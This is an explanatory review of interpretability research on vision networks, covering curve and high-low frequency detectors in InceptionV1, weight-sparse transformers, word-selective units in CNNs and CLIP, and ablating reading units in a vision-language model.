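*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the rotation test for mixed3b. Gorton ran each image and its mirror image through InceptionV1 at 16 angles, making 32 versions, and trained a second network to predict the layer's activations for all 32 from the activations for the original alone. Each feature in the second network has a separate block of numbers for every version, and comparing the blocks shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged. The curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after 180 degrees.

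This difference is expected, because a line looks the same after half a turn, while a curve faces the other way. Gorton's method also grouped the features into families without being given the families in advance, so it is less likely that the original team saw a curve family only because they were looking for one.

### Drawing curves and angles

Photographs aren't labeled with the angle or radius of the curves in them, and rotating a photograph changes only the angle. The team therefore wrote a program to draw curves at a chosen angle and radius, and recorded how strongly each drawing activated each neuron.

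Some of these simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet. The neuron's activations have a much longer tail than a bell curve, under which a real image would essentially never activate it this strongly. If we assume that the neuron is at zero in 89 per cent of cases, that its positive activations are exactly exponential and that the standard deviation includes the zeros, about two patches in a million would activate it as strongly, so photographs could occasionally match the drawings.

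The drawn curves that excited a neuron most had about the same angle and curvature as its feature visualisation. This is strong evidence that the curve itself causes the response, because a drawing has no clock face, fur or wheel to account for it. The drawing program also takes no information from the neuron, so unlike feature visualisation, it can't exploit quirks of the network. The hidden circuits that Geirhos and colleagues built could still treat drawings differently from photographs. But in an ordinary network, it would be quite a coincidence if photographs, optimised images and drawings all pointed to curves at the same angle for different reasons.

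The neurons responded to a wide range of radii. Each neuron responded to a wider range of angles when the curve was tighter, so a plot of its activation against radius and angle was roughly triangular. This is because a tighter curve of the same length contains more orientations. An arc 60 pixels long turns through 115 degrees if its radius is 30 pixels, but only 14 degrees if its radius is 240. A tight arc can therefore be well off a neuron's preferred angle overall and still contain a stretch at that angle.

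The team also varied whether the curves had colour and whether the shapes were filled in. As the photographs had suggested, these properties made little difference. However, Olah and colleagues report that the neurons respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve have different colours. The particular colours seem to hardly matter.

A neuron that tolerates so many radii might respond to any shape with an edge at the right orientation, not just to curves. To check this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines and varied their orientation and sharpness. The neuron responded in two narrow bands of orientation and sharpness, each where one of the lines aligned with its preferred curve. It responded most strongly where the bands met, at the angle that most resembled the curve.

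The team then rounded off the corner in stages until the angle became a smooth arc. The strongest response increased at every stage, and the space between the two bands gradually filled in. The neuron responds to partial matches, but it responds more as a shape gets closer to a curve, which counts against the idea that it responds equally to any edge with the right orientation.

The neurons also responded weakly to straight edges within a narrow range of angles. One can think of a straight edge as a curve with an infinite radius, so this response is a natural limit of their tolerance for different radii. But it means that weak firing alone doesn't show that a curve is present. Olah and colleagues claim only that the neurons don't fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners, and the drawings support that.

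### Fragile responses

The neurons' responses to the drawings had thin streaks, in which a change in angle or radius that a person could barely see altered the activation by several standard deviations. Ordinary photographs would not have revealed this problem. The team called the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and had found the same problem in other families of neurons, as early as the network's second layer.

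The researchers had varied only two properties, and an image has many thousands of pixels, so they expected much worse cases to exist. An adversary who could adjust every pixel might be able to turn a curve neuron on or off without visibly changing the curve. The neurons are curve detectors in the sense that curves typically make them fire, but a particular curve can fail to do so for no reason a person could see.

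Later researchers may miss this, depending on how they plot their results. To compare many neurons at once, the team introduced the radial tuning curve, which shows the stimulus's orientation as an angle around a circle and the neuron's activation as the distance from the centre. A neuron with one preferred angle looks like a petal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used such plots for features in vision transformers, a more recent kind of image network, and took the highest activation among all the drawings at each angle. This is a sensible way to find a feature's preferred angle, but it leaves out every drawing at that angle to which the feature failed to respond.

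### Combing

Short lines perpendicular to a curve, on either side of it, excite the curve neurons further. The team called this combing, because in feature visualisations the lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. When the team used the curve family to trace curves in photographs, combing caused unwanted perpendicular lines to branch off from the traced edges.

They considered several explanations without settling on one:

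- Wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, so many of the curves in photographs may come with perpendicular lines.
- Combing might let the network use curve detectors to help detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines might make a curve stand out more from its surroundings than a plain background does.
- Combing might be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors, with no use of its own.

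The explanations for combing have different implications for what the neurons detect. If the first is right, the neurons have learned to respond partly to spokes and marks, which merely tend to accompany curves. That would be a minor failure of causality. If the last is right, combing has little to do with the neurons' function.

Combing also occurs in line detectors and in nearly every other shape detector built from lines. This seems to favour an explanation that isn't specific to curves, since wheels and clocks don't obviously account for combing on straight lines. But straight lines in photographs might also have perpendicular lines along them, like the rungs of a ladder, so the question remains open. Whatever the explanation, combing adds to the neurons' response to curves, and the drawings show that curves without perpendicular lines are enough to excite them strongly.

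### Gaps between the angles

The radial tuning curves show that the curve neurons together only roughly cover the full 360 degrees, although Olah and colleagues wrote that they cover all of it. The plot for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no curve neuron has its peak.

Double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help to fill the gaps between the angles that other curve detectors cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* repeated the drawing test, confirmed that the neurons leave gaps, and found sparse autoencoder features that fill some of them. The autoencoder also split the double curve detector 3b:359 mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Retraining the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on activity weakened the third feature and strengthened the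 other two, so the third was probably a flaw in the method. If so, 3b:359 is a polysemantic neuron shared by two curve features, and the claim that curve detectors form a complete family is closer to the truth for directions in the layer than for single neurons.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), one of whom was on the 2020 team, go further and argue that the neurons and the autoencoder's features are parts of something continuous. They trained a network that represents activations using blocks of several directions instead of single directions, and repeated the drawing test. One block, allotted 16 dimensions, was active for curves at every angle. As the drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output moved around a closed loop. In their view, each curve neuron responds to one part of this loop, and the ten neurons together cover it coarsely, with gaps.

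They described the loop by splitting it into harmonics, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times in one full turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of its variance. The first harmonic alone is too wide to describe a neuron with a narrow bump, as an invented example shows. Let θ be the difference between a curve's angle and the neuron's preferred angle. At 60 degrees, a response of cos θ is still half its peak, while cos θ + 0.5 cos 2θ has fallen from 1.5 to 0.25, a sixth of its peak. If the second harmonic is much stronger, as in cos θ + 2 cos 2θ, the response is 3 at the preferred angle and 1 at the opposite one, so the neuron has a second, weaker peak 180 degrees away.

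One block covers every angle, and a few harmonics describe most of its output, which supports the continuous view of Fel and colleagues. The closed loop alone doesn't support it. Angles repeat after a full turn, so ten separate neurons with a bump each would also produce a loop. Enough harmonics can also describe any loop, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge, but their result differs greatly from a random baseline. The continuous view doesn't contradict the measurements from 2020, because a neuron can respond reliably to curves at one angle and still be only one of many possible readings of a continuous variable.

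### The curve family through four layers

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers. The first is conv2d2, the network's third convolutional layer, which has two types. Concentric curve neurons respond best to several small curves nested inside one another, all facing the same way. The team thought these help later neurons tolerate a wide range of radii. Combed edge neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out at right angles, and contribute to combing in later layers. The neurons in conv2d2 also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from the preferred angle, which the team called echoes.

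In the next layer, mixed3a, the curve neurons no longer require nested curves, but they still have echoes. The echoes disappear in mixed3b because opposing curves push the sum well below zero, as the measurements of 3b:379 showed, and the ReLU removes negative values. The connections between these layers can explain the change, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that hand-built neurons based on the same principles respond to the drawn curves in about the same way as the real ones. Human vision may have a similar echo, since Bell and colleagues also found a secondary peak in the curvature after-effect at 180 degrees.

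The last of the four layers, mixed4a, combines curves into complex shapes such as spirals and is the first to represent three-dimensional geometry. Several of its neurons still respond to drawn curves. From these responses alone, one of them, 4a:406, looks like an imperfect detector for upward-facing curves, with unexplained weaker responses at two other angles.

The photographs that excite 4a:406 show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the team preferred to call it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. A tilted rim looks like an ellipse, which has curves facing in several directions, and this might explain the extra responses.

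The drawings suggested the wrong label for 4a:406 because the program could only draw shapes that the researchers had thought to test. The photographs corrected that label, whereas for 3b:379 they had raised a question about clocks that rotation and drawings could answer. The team still regarded the choice between an abstract shape and a familiar object for 4a:406 as partly a matter of judgement. Testing the neuron with drawings of plain ellipses could make the choice clearer. If the ellipses excited it as much as photographs of cups do, "tilted circle" would be the better label. A much weaker response would suggest that the neuron depends on something else about cups and pans.

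## Evidence from weights: how curve and high-low frequency detectors are built

Testing a neuron with drawings shows only how it responds to the shapes the researcher thought to draw. The neuron's weights are the same for every image, so in principle they can reveal anything that would make it fire, and how it does so. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares reading weights to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A weight means little until one knows what the neurons at both ends of it respond to, so the paper uses each neuron's feature visualisation as a kind of variable name. The method therefore depends on those names being right, because a wrong name leads to a wrong reading of the neuron's weights.

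### Reading a grid of weights

A neuron in a convolutional layer has one weight for every channel of the previous layer at every position in its window. If the window is 5 by 5 and the previous layer has 256 channels, the neuron has 6,400 weights. The 25 weights for a single channel form a grid that shows where in the window that channel's activation raises the neuron's sum and where it lowers it.

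The curve neurons in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and from less sophisticated curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues looked at the grids between early and late curve detectors. When the two detect curves at about the same angle, the positive weights form an arc with the shape of the curve itself, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. Here is an invented grid for a late neuron that detects arches, with its weights for an early arch detector:

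| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Row 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that an arch in the image follows the positive weights. The early detector has an activation of 2.0 at the top of the arch (row 2, column 3), 1.5 on either side of it, and 0.5 at the outer cells of row 3, where the arch slopes more steeply. With a bias of −1.0, the late neuron's sum is

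0.8 × 2.0 + 2 × (0.5 × 1.5) + 2 × (0.4 × 0.5) − 1.0 = 2.5,

so it fires with an activation of 2.5. If the arch is one row lower, most of it falls on the slightly negative weights. The sum is then −1.3 and the neuron is silent at this position, although the same weights applied one step further down give 2.5 again.

Early detectors for curves at the opposite angle have negative weights along the same arc. Suppose these are the positive weights in the table with their signs reversed, and that a U-shaped curve touches the top of the arc. The early U detector has activations of 1.5, 2.0 and 1.5 in the middle of row 2, so it contributes −3.1. Early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. If this weak response is half as strong as the normal one, the early arch detector contributes 1.55. Without the negative weights, the late neuron would fire on the U with an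 activation of 0.55. With them, the sum is 1.55 − 3.1 − 1.0 = −2.55, which the ReLU turns into zero.

Olah and colleagues found this arrangement in every pair of early and full curve detectors they examined. When the two detectors' angles differ slightly, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the detectors align better.

### From edges to circles

The same principle applies at every layer, starting from the pixels. The first layer contains mostly colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, each of which responds to an edge at one angle with a particular side dark. Neurons in the second layer combine Gabor filters that differ only in which side is dark, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of the work, Rohin Shah describes how Gabor filters then combine into "proto-lines", which form lines and early curves,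 which form the full curve detectors. At each stage, the detector for the simpler shape has positive weights to the detector for the larger shape wherever the larger shape runs in the same direction. For example, a horizontal line detector excites an arch detector at the top of the arch, where the arch is briefly horizontal.

Later neurons combine curves into other shapes. A circle detector looks for arches at the top of its window and U-shapes at the bottom. The reverse arrangement detects what the researchers call an evolute, a pattern of curves that face away from the middle. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues found these arrangements at several sizes. Small curve detectors feed into a small circle detector in mixed3a, medium ones into an evolute detector in mixed3b, and large ones into detectors for both shapes in mixed4a, the layer with the spirals. These weights help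 to show that the network uses its curve neurons as curve detectors. If the neurons mostly signalled something else, such as clocks, it would be odd for later neurons to arrange them into circles.

The wiring also suggests how combing, the curve neurons' response to short perpendicular lines, could be a side effect of how they are built. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curve Detectors* that a curve detector has to distinguish a single strong curve from a repeating texture of parallel lines. One way is to let parallel lines reduce its sum, but only up to a limit. Positive weights on perpendicular edge neurons in the second layer would do this. Those neurons stop firing when a line crosses them at right angles, so a parallel line next to the curve would remove their contribution to the sum, but no more than that. The same positive weights would make the curve neuron respond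 to short perpendicular lines.

### Rotated features have rotated weights

Turn the arch in the example a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that it bulges to the left. The early activations turn with it: those in row 2 move to column 2, and they now come from the early detector for left-bulging curves. A late neuron for left-bulging curves will fire with the same activation of 2.5 if its grid for that early detector is the original grid after a quarter turn. Olah and colleagues write this symmetry as

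*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*)),

where *W*(*a* → *b*) is the weight from neuron *a* to neuron *b* and *T* is the rotation, which changes both a neuron's position and its preferred angle. Two neurons with the same relative angle and position therefore have the same weight between them, whichever way the pair is facing.

Convolution guarantees this equation when *T* shifts the image, because a layer uses the same weights at every position, but nothing in InceptionV1's design guarantees it for rotations, so that symmetry must come from training. This symmetry leaves far fewer grids to study. A hundred grids connect ten early curve detectors to ten late ones, but if the symmetry were exact and the angles evenly spaced, ten grids would determine the rest. Shah estimates a reduction of about fifty-fold for the whole curve circuit.

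But the symmetry isn't exact. Rotating a 5 by 5 grid by 36 degrees doesn't line its cells up with the original grid, and the real angles have gaps. Olah and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four curve neurons 90 degrees apart, which they selected for their clean weights and even spacing. They also warn that one member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, and that someone who studies only one member and assumes the rest are copies would miss this.

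They tested the idea by training another network with half its neurons forced to have 16 rotated copies and the other half forced to ignore rotation. They did not tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. Still, at the level of mixed3b it had learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors, which they count as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the evidence is that the network learned to use them for curves.

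### A curve detector with hand-set weights

If this account of the circuit is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. Olah's slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) describe a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors. Shah says that the network has around 50,000 parameters and that the author set them without looking at the original network's weights.

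*Curve Circuits* reports that, on drawn curves, the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. "Zoom In" had already said that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Neither description quantifies the match. According to Shah, the hand-set version also lacks the originals' robustness to colours and textures.

That omission matters because the comparison uses plain drawings of curves, which have no fur, glare or shadow. The reimplementation is strong evidence that this kind of wiring is enough to detect curves at a given angle, and that at least one person understood it well enough to write it down. But it doesn't explain how the natural neurons detect curves on so many different surfaces, which is a large part of the difficulty of finding curves in photographs.

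Building a copy also can't show whether the natural neurons do anything else, because the copy will lack whatever the researchers didn't understand about the circuit. If the natural neurons had a rare second trigger in their smaller weights, the copy could match them on every drawn curve and still lack that trigger.

### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of neurons that the researchers had not expected to find. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine texture (high spatial frequency) on one side of their receptive field and coarse or smooth texture (low spatial frequency) on the other. Each prefers a limited range of directions, and together they cover the full circle. Their discovery helps address the possible concern that researchers only understand the neurons they expected to find. Curve detectors could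 raise that concern because curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect, and biologists had already found curve detectors in animals.

Photographs that excite high-low frequency detectors typically show a detailed object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also fire where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, and on the text of a watermark, so they respond to a change in texture whether or not an object ends there.

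There are at least two ways to build a high-low frequency detector. It could get its direction from earlier neurons that already compare the textures on two sides, or it could combine neurons that have no direction by putting them on different sides. Schubert and colleagues found that most of the strong weights from conv2d2 came from two groups of neurons. For a detector of fine texture on the left, one group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, while the other does the reverse. The same two groups appeared for every detector in the family, in different spatial arrangements.

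To check that the groups were real, the team used a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights as the sum of a few simple patterns. Each pattern has a list of channels, each with a positive strength, and a grid showing where those channels excite or inhibit. Two patterns captured most of the structure. The team then showed the network single-frequency images, varying the frequency and angle. The channels in one list responded to high frequencies and those in the other to low ones, and both were mostly unaffected by the angle.

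The two grids are close to mirror images in sign: where one excites, the other inhibits. If they were exact opposites, the detector's sum would be, apart from its bias,

Σ *s*(*p*) × (*H*(*p*) − *L*(*p*)), summed over all positions *p*,

where *H*(*p*) and *L*(*p*) are the strengths of fine and coarse texture at *p*, and *s*(*p*) is positive on one side of the window and negative on the other. For an invented example with only two positions, let *s* be 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Feathers have *H* − *L* = 3 and blurred sky has *H* − *L* = −2. Feathers on the left and sky on the right give 3 + 2 = 5. Feathers on both sides give 3 − 3 = 0, and so does sky on both sides. With the feathers on the right, the sum is −5 and the ReLU silences the neuron. This simple comparison is all it takes to ignore uniform texture and respond to a change in one direction.

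Neuron 181 in conv2d2 already detects a contrast between textures, but the high-low frequency detector 3a:70 uses it as one more source of high-frequency signal rather than using its orientation. The high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may be why those colours dominate the fine-textured side of the feature visualisations. InceptionV1 has a bottleneck with few channels between these two layers, which might have helped to produce such tidy groups. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

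In the next layer, mixed3b, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons there with the strongest overall connections to the whole family, eight were boundary detectors of some kind. Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries by combining edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines and changes of texture. Detectors for both directions excite it, so it responds whichever side has the fine texture. A neuron that responds when part of an object continues without a break can have negative weights on the detectors that would signal a boundary there.

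High-low frequency detectors surprised the people who found them, so they are better evidence than curve detectors that the method can uncover something new. Researchers could also tell from the weights, but not from activations alone, whether these neurons compute direction themselves or receive it from earlier neurons.

### Problems with reading weights

The description of the curve circuit above leaves out a lot. For example, the grids show multiplied-out weights, which ignore the ReLU in the narrow step between layers. Researchers can use the same shortcut to look several layers back, but Voss and colleagues show that it can make a strong connection disappear.

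One example is the boundary detector 3b:345. Let *A* and *B* be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. In simplified form, one high-low detector computes ReLU(*A* − *B*) and its opposite computes ReLU(*B* − *A*). The boundary detector adds them to get the size of the difference, so *A* = 5 and *B* = 1 gives 4 + 0 = 4. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *A*) = 0 for every image. Someone reading only the multiplied-out weights would therefore conclude that fine texture has no effect on the boundary detector, although it is one of the detector's main inputs.

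Researchers usually start with the largest weights, and at some point it becomes impractical to go through the smaller ones. Suppose a neuron has 200 inputs with weights of 0.02 or −0.02, each with an activation of 1. If the signs are random, their total will typically be about 0.3, which is small compared with the 3.5 in the arch example. But if some kind of image activates only inputs with positive weights, 200 such inputs would add 4. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights that anything besides curves makes curve neurons fire, but they say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. The weights therefore support the claim of purity but don't prove it.

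Polysemantic neurons make weights even harder to interpret, because a weight may serve any of a neuron's meanings. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them has 25 possible readings. For example, a positive weight from a neuron that helps represent both dogs and cars might be there for either one. Splitting neurons into features with a sparse autoencoder, as Gorton did for InceptionV1, may help separate the meanings, but there are still many connections between the resulting features.

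### Transformers with few connections

Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with few nonzero weights would not have the long tail of small weights, but thought it speculative whether the results would apply to ordinary networks. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

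The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of elements that could still do it while all the others were held at their average activation. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted its training text about as well.

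The circuit for closing strings has 12 elements and nine connections. An early feed-forward block produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark closes the string. This description omits no small weights. But the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only nine belong to this circuit. Some of the elements also had other meanings elsewhere in the training text.

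Another circuit let the team predict a failure. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and closes a list with two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. A long list should therefore dilute the signal. The full model did start to close longer nested lists with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close a flat list with two. This is a demanding test of the team's interpretation of the weights, because the predictions concern inputs outside the original task and the whole model, not just the extracted circuit.

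Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable capability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the most advanced systems. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

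They also tried to use a sparse model to understand a dense one, training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. The dense model must therefore represent something close to the sparse model's signal, but a successful edit at one point doesn't show that the two models compute it with the same connections.

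## Units that respond to letters and written words in images

A letter is a small arrangement of lines and curves, so an image network could recognise one by combining simpler detectors, as InceptionV1 does for circles. Several teams have looked for units that respond specifically to writing, and many used the human brain as a guide. People who learn to read develop a region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, the visual word form area, that responds more to written words than to other things they see.

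### Teaching an image network to read

In *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words* (2021), Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify pictures and then to recognise written words regardless of case, font and size. They were testing the idea that reading takes over part of a visual system that first recognised faces and objects.

CEA's *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), an announcement from the French research institute where part of the team works, gives the number of words as 1,000 and describes two versions of the network. In one, every unit in the layer before the output connected to all the outputs. In the other, only some of those units could drive the word outputs, reflecting the hypothesis that existing connections with language areas determine the location of the brain's reading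 region.

The network came to represent words with a small set of reading-selective units. Silencing these units specifically impaired its reading, which is evidence that the network used them. In the version with restricted wiring, though, the design almost guarantees some impairment of this kind, because silencing every unit that drives the word outputs would leave those outputs with no input. The fully connected version is therefore the fairer test.

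The 2021 experiments used only one script, so they couldn't show whether the units preferred the script the network had learned or writing in general. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) trained separate networks on English, French, Chinese, and two Indian languages with their own scripts, Telugu and Malayalam. They also trained bilingual networks, some on English and French and others on English and Chinese. All were copies of CORnet-Z, a small convolutional network whose layers are named after stages of the brain's visual system (V1, V2, V4 and IT).

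Every network first learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The "literate" networks then also learned 1,000 words, from 1,300 pictures of each word in different positions, sizes and fonts. The "illiterate" networks trained for the same time on photographs alone. The French networks recognised 88 per cent of test words, which were in fonts not used in training. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 36.8 to 36.4 per cent.

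Agrawal and Dehaene counted a unit as word-selective if its average response to words was more than three standard deviations above its average response to faces, houses, bodies and tools. They applied this rule to the 512 units in the layer before the output, each of which averages one IT channel over all positions. Illiterate networks had about four word-selective units on average, and literate ones had between 40 and 100.

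Many more units responded to the script that a network had learned than to other scripts, but some did respond to scripts it had not learned. The English networks had more units for Malayalam than for Chinese, presumably because Malayalam and Latin letters are often round. In the networks that had learned English and French, nearly every unit that was selective for one language was also selective for the other. In those that had learned English and Chinese, 75 per cent of the units for Chinese also responded to English, and 84 per cent of the units for English also responded to Chinese.

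These units are, at most, specific to a script. None of them could detect French, since they respond just as readily to English. A classifier given the activations of a whole layer could still tell French from English, so the network does represent their spelling differences, but in combinations of units.

### How the units code letters and their positions

To find out what the units respond to within a word, Agrawal and Dehaene focused on the French networks. They described each word with 208 zeros and ones, one for each of 26 letters at each of eight positions, and modeled each unit's activation as a weighted sum of these numbers. The model fit best when they counted positions from both ends of the word, so that the letters of WORD fill the first two and the last two positions.

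Some units had large weights for a letter wherever it appeared, but most had large weights for one or a few letters at a particular position. Suppose a unit has a weight of 3 for R in second place, 2 for M in last place, and zero for everything else. Its activation is 5 for FROM and 2 for FORM, so it helps distinguish two words with the same letters.

A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so it isn't obvious how a unit could respond to the first letter of a word wherever the word appears. To trace how this develops, the researchers made strings, such as "xoxx", from one letter that a unit preferred and several copies of the letter it responded to least. They varied the position of the string in the image and of the preferred letter in the string. The table shows the preferred letter's position in the image, in letter widths from the left.

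| String starts at | Preferred letter 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A unit that responds to its letter at one place in the image, such as place 4, fires along a diagonal of the table, while a unit that responds to the first letter of a string fires down the whole first column. Every word-selective unit in V1 followed the diagonal pattern, but in the layer before the output only 3.4 per cent did, and 83.1 per cent responded to a position within the string.

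The intermediate layers contain a simpler kind of unit that can be mistaken for a first-letter unit. It responds to a letter with a blank space on its left, which only the first letter has in an ordinary string. Agrawal and Dehaene call this a space bigram, meaning a pair of characters in which one is a space. To distinguish the two kinds of unit, they put spaces between the letters, as in "x o x", so that every letter had a blank on its left. One V2 unit, which preferred J at the third place in the image, now responded to a J there whenever a blank preceded it, even in the middle of the string. Units in IT still responded only to the first letter.

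The weights suggest how IT encodes a letter's position in a word. One IT unit preferred G at the start of a word. Some of its inputs from V4 responded to G anywhere within a wide area, and others responded to several round letters, but only to the right of a space. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one input of each kind has a weight of 1 and the IT unit has a bias of −1.5, a G at the start activates both inputs and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. A G in the middle, or an O at the start, activates only one input, so the sum is −0.5 and the unit stays silent. Units that preferred a letter in the middle of a word had negative weights on space bigrams, which suppress these units when the letter is at either end.

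The case for curve detectors also rested on controlled drawings and a plausible circuit in the weights, but the evidence here is weaker. Although a program sorted all the units' responses into types, which avoids hand-picking, the description of the wiring is based on a few example units.

### Comparison with the word form area

The networks share several properties with the brain's word form area, which also responds more strongly to scripts a person can read than to others. Zhan, Pallier and colleagues (2023), in *Does the visual word form area split in bilingual readers?*, scanned 21 readers of English and French at high resolution and found several small patches of cortex selective for words, with almost complete overlap between the languages. Agrawal and Dehaene, who both worked on that study, add that readers of English and Chinese had some spots specific to one language. Their bilingual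 networks showed a similar contrast.

The networks may also help to explain why people can read words with jumbled middle letters. The units' position preferences were sharp at the ends of words and broader in the middle, so swapping two middle letters changes their activations less. But *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* (Agrawal, Hari and Arun, 2020) also explains how people handle jumbled words, using a simpler model whose neurons respond to letter shapes and add up their responses across a string. Human reading errors therefore aren't enough to show that the brain uses space bigrams.

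Brain scans are too coarse to settle the matter either, since even a small patch in a high-resolution scan contains a great many neurons. Two systems could code letters quite differently and still show the same overlap between languages. Agrawal and Dehaene say that a thorough test will need dense recordings of neurons in the word form area. Their networks also learned words only as visual categories, whereas in people the sounds of language influence how the visual system represents writing, according to CEA's announcement.

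### CLIP's multimodal neurons

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures with accompanying text, a setup that favors connecting writing with what it refers to. One part of the model turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with those of candidate labels and picks the closest.

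In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) used feature visualisation and dataset examples to study single neurons in CLIP's image encoder. They found neurons that responded to one subject in very different forms. The Spider-Man neuron fires for photographs of people in the costume, comic drawings and text in an image. Other neurons responded to public figures.

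A neuron that seems to respond to both Spider-Man's appearance and his name might be responding to only one of them, as with the clocks that excited a curve neuron, since a photograph of him might have his name printed on it. Images that contain only the text avoid this problem. The neuron's response to them is hard to explain by strokes alone, because the letters of "Spider" and a masked face have hardly any shape in common. The neuron must get its input from earlier units that distinguish some letter strings from others, though it might also fire for similar words or for spiders.

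Goh and colleagues found that adding text to an image could change CLIP's answer. In their best-known example, CLIP classified an apple correctly until someone labelled it "iPod". Handwritten words in a photograph were often enough to make CLIP misclassify it, and OpenAI called these typographic attacks.

Multimodal neurons could explain this. Suppose that one neuron responds to apples, another responds to iPods, and the label matches whichever is more active. A plain apple gives activations of 3 and 0. If the written word alone raises the iPod neuron to 5, the label becomes "iPod", because later stages receive only the 5, which is the same whether an object or a word produced it. The attack proves that writing affects the output, but not that it does so through these neurons. The explanation is plausible because, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, images of text can often control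 the neurons' activations.

Later work found that much of CLIP's ability to read depends on a small part of the model. *Dyslexify* (2025) alters selected attention heads in newer, transformer-based versions of CLIP to protect the models from typographic attacks. It alters 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest. The altered models were bad at reading. In a test that involved picking the word in a picture from a short list, the smallest model's accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, to 25 per cent. An attention head is a much larger component than a neuron, so we can't tell from this result whether any single neuron in these models responds to words.

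### Removing word-selective units from vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which generates text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found that some neurons in the language model also respond to particular image content, and that altering them can remove concepts from the model's captions.

In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues looked for units in Qwen2-VL-72B that respond to writing. They borrowed a set of images that neuroscientists use to find the word form area: written words, scrambled words, faces and objects. They ranked the units by *t*-statistic, which divides the difference between a unit's average responses to words and to the other images by a measure of how much its responses vary.

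The team tested reading with a dyslexia screening task, in which the model classifies an image of a letter string as a real word, like "animal", or an invented one, like "ablood". They set growing fractions of the top-ranked units to zero until accuracy on 400 such strings fell below 65 per cent, their threshold for dyslexia. To reach that point, they had to zero 6.89 per cent of the units in the language model's feed-forward blocks, which would be about 158,000 units in a model with as many neurons as the largest LLaMA-2.

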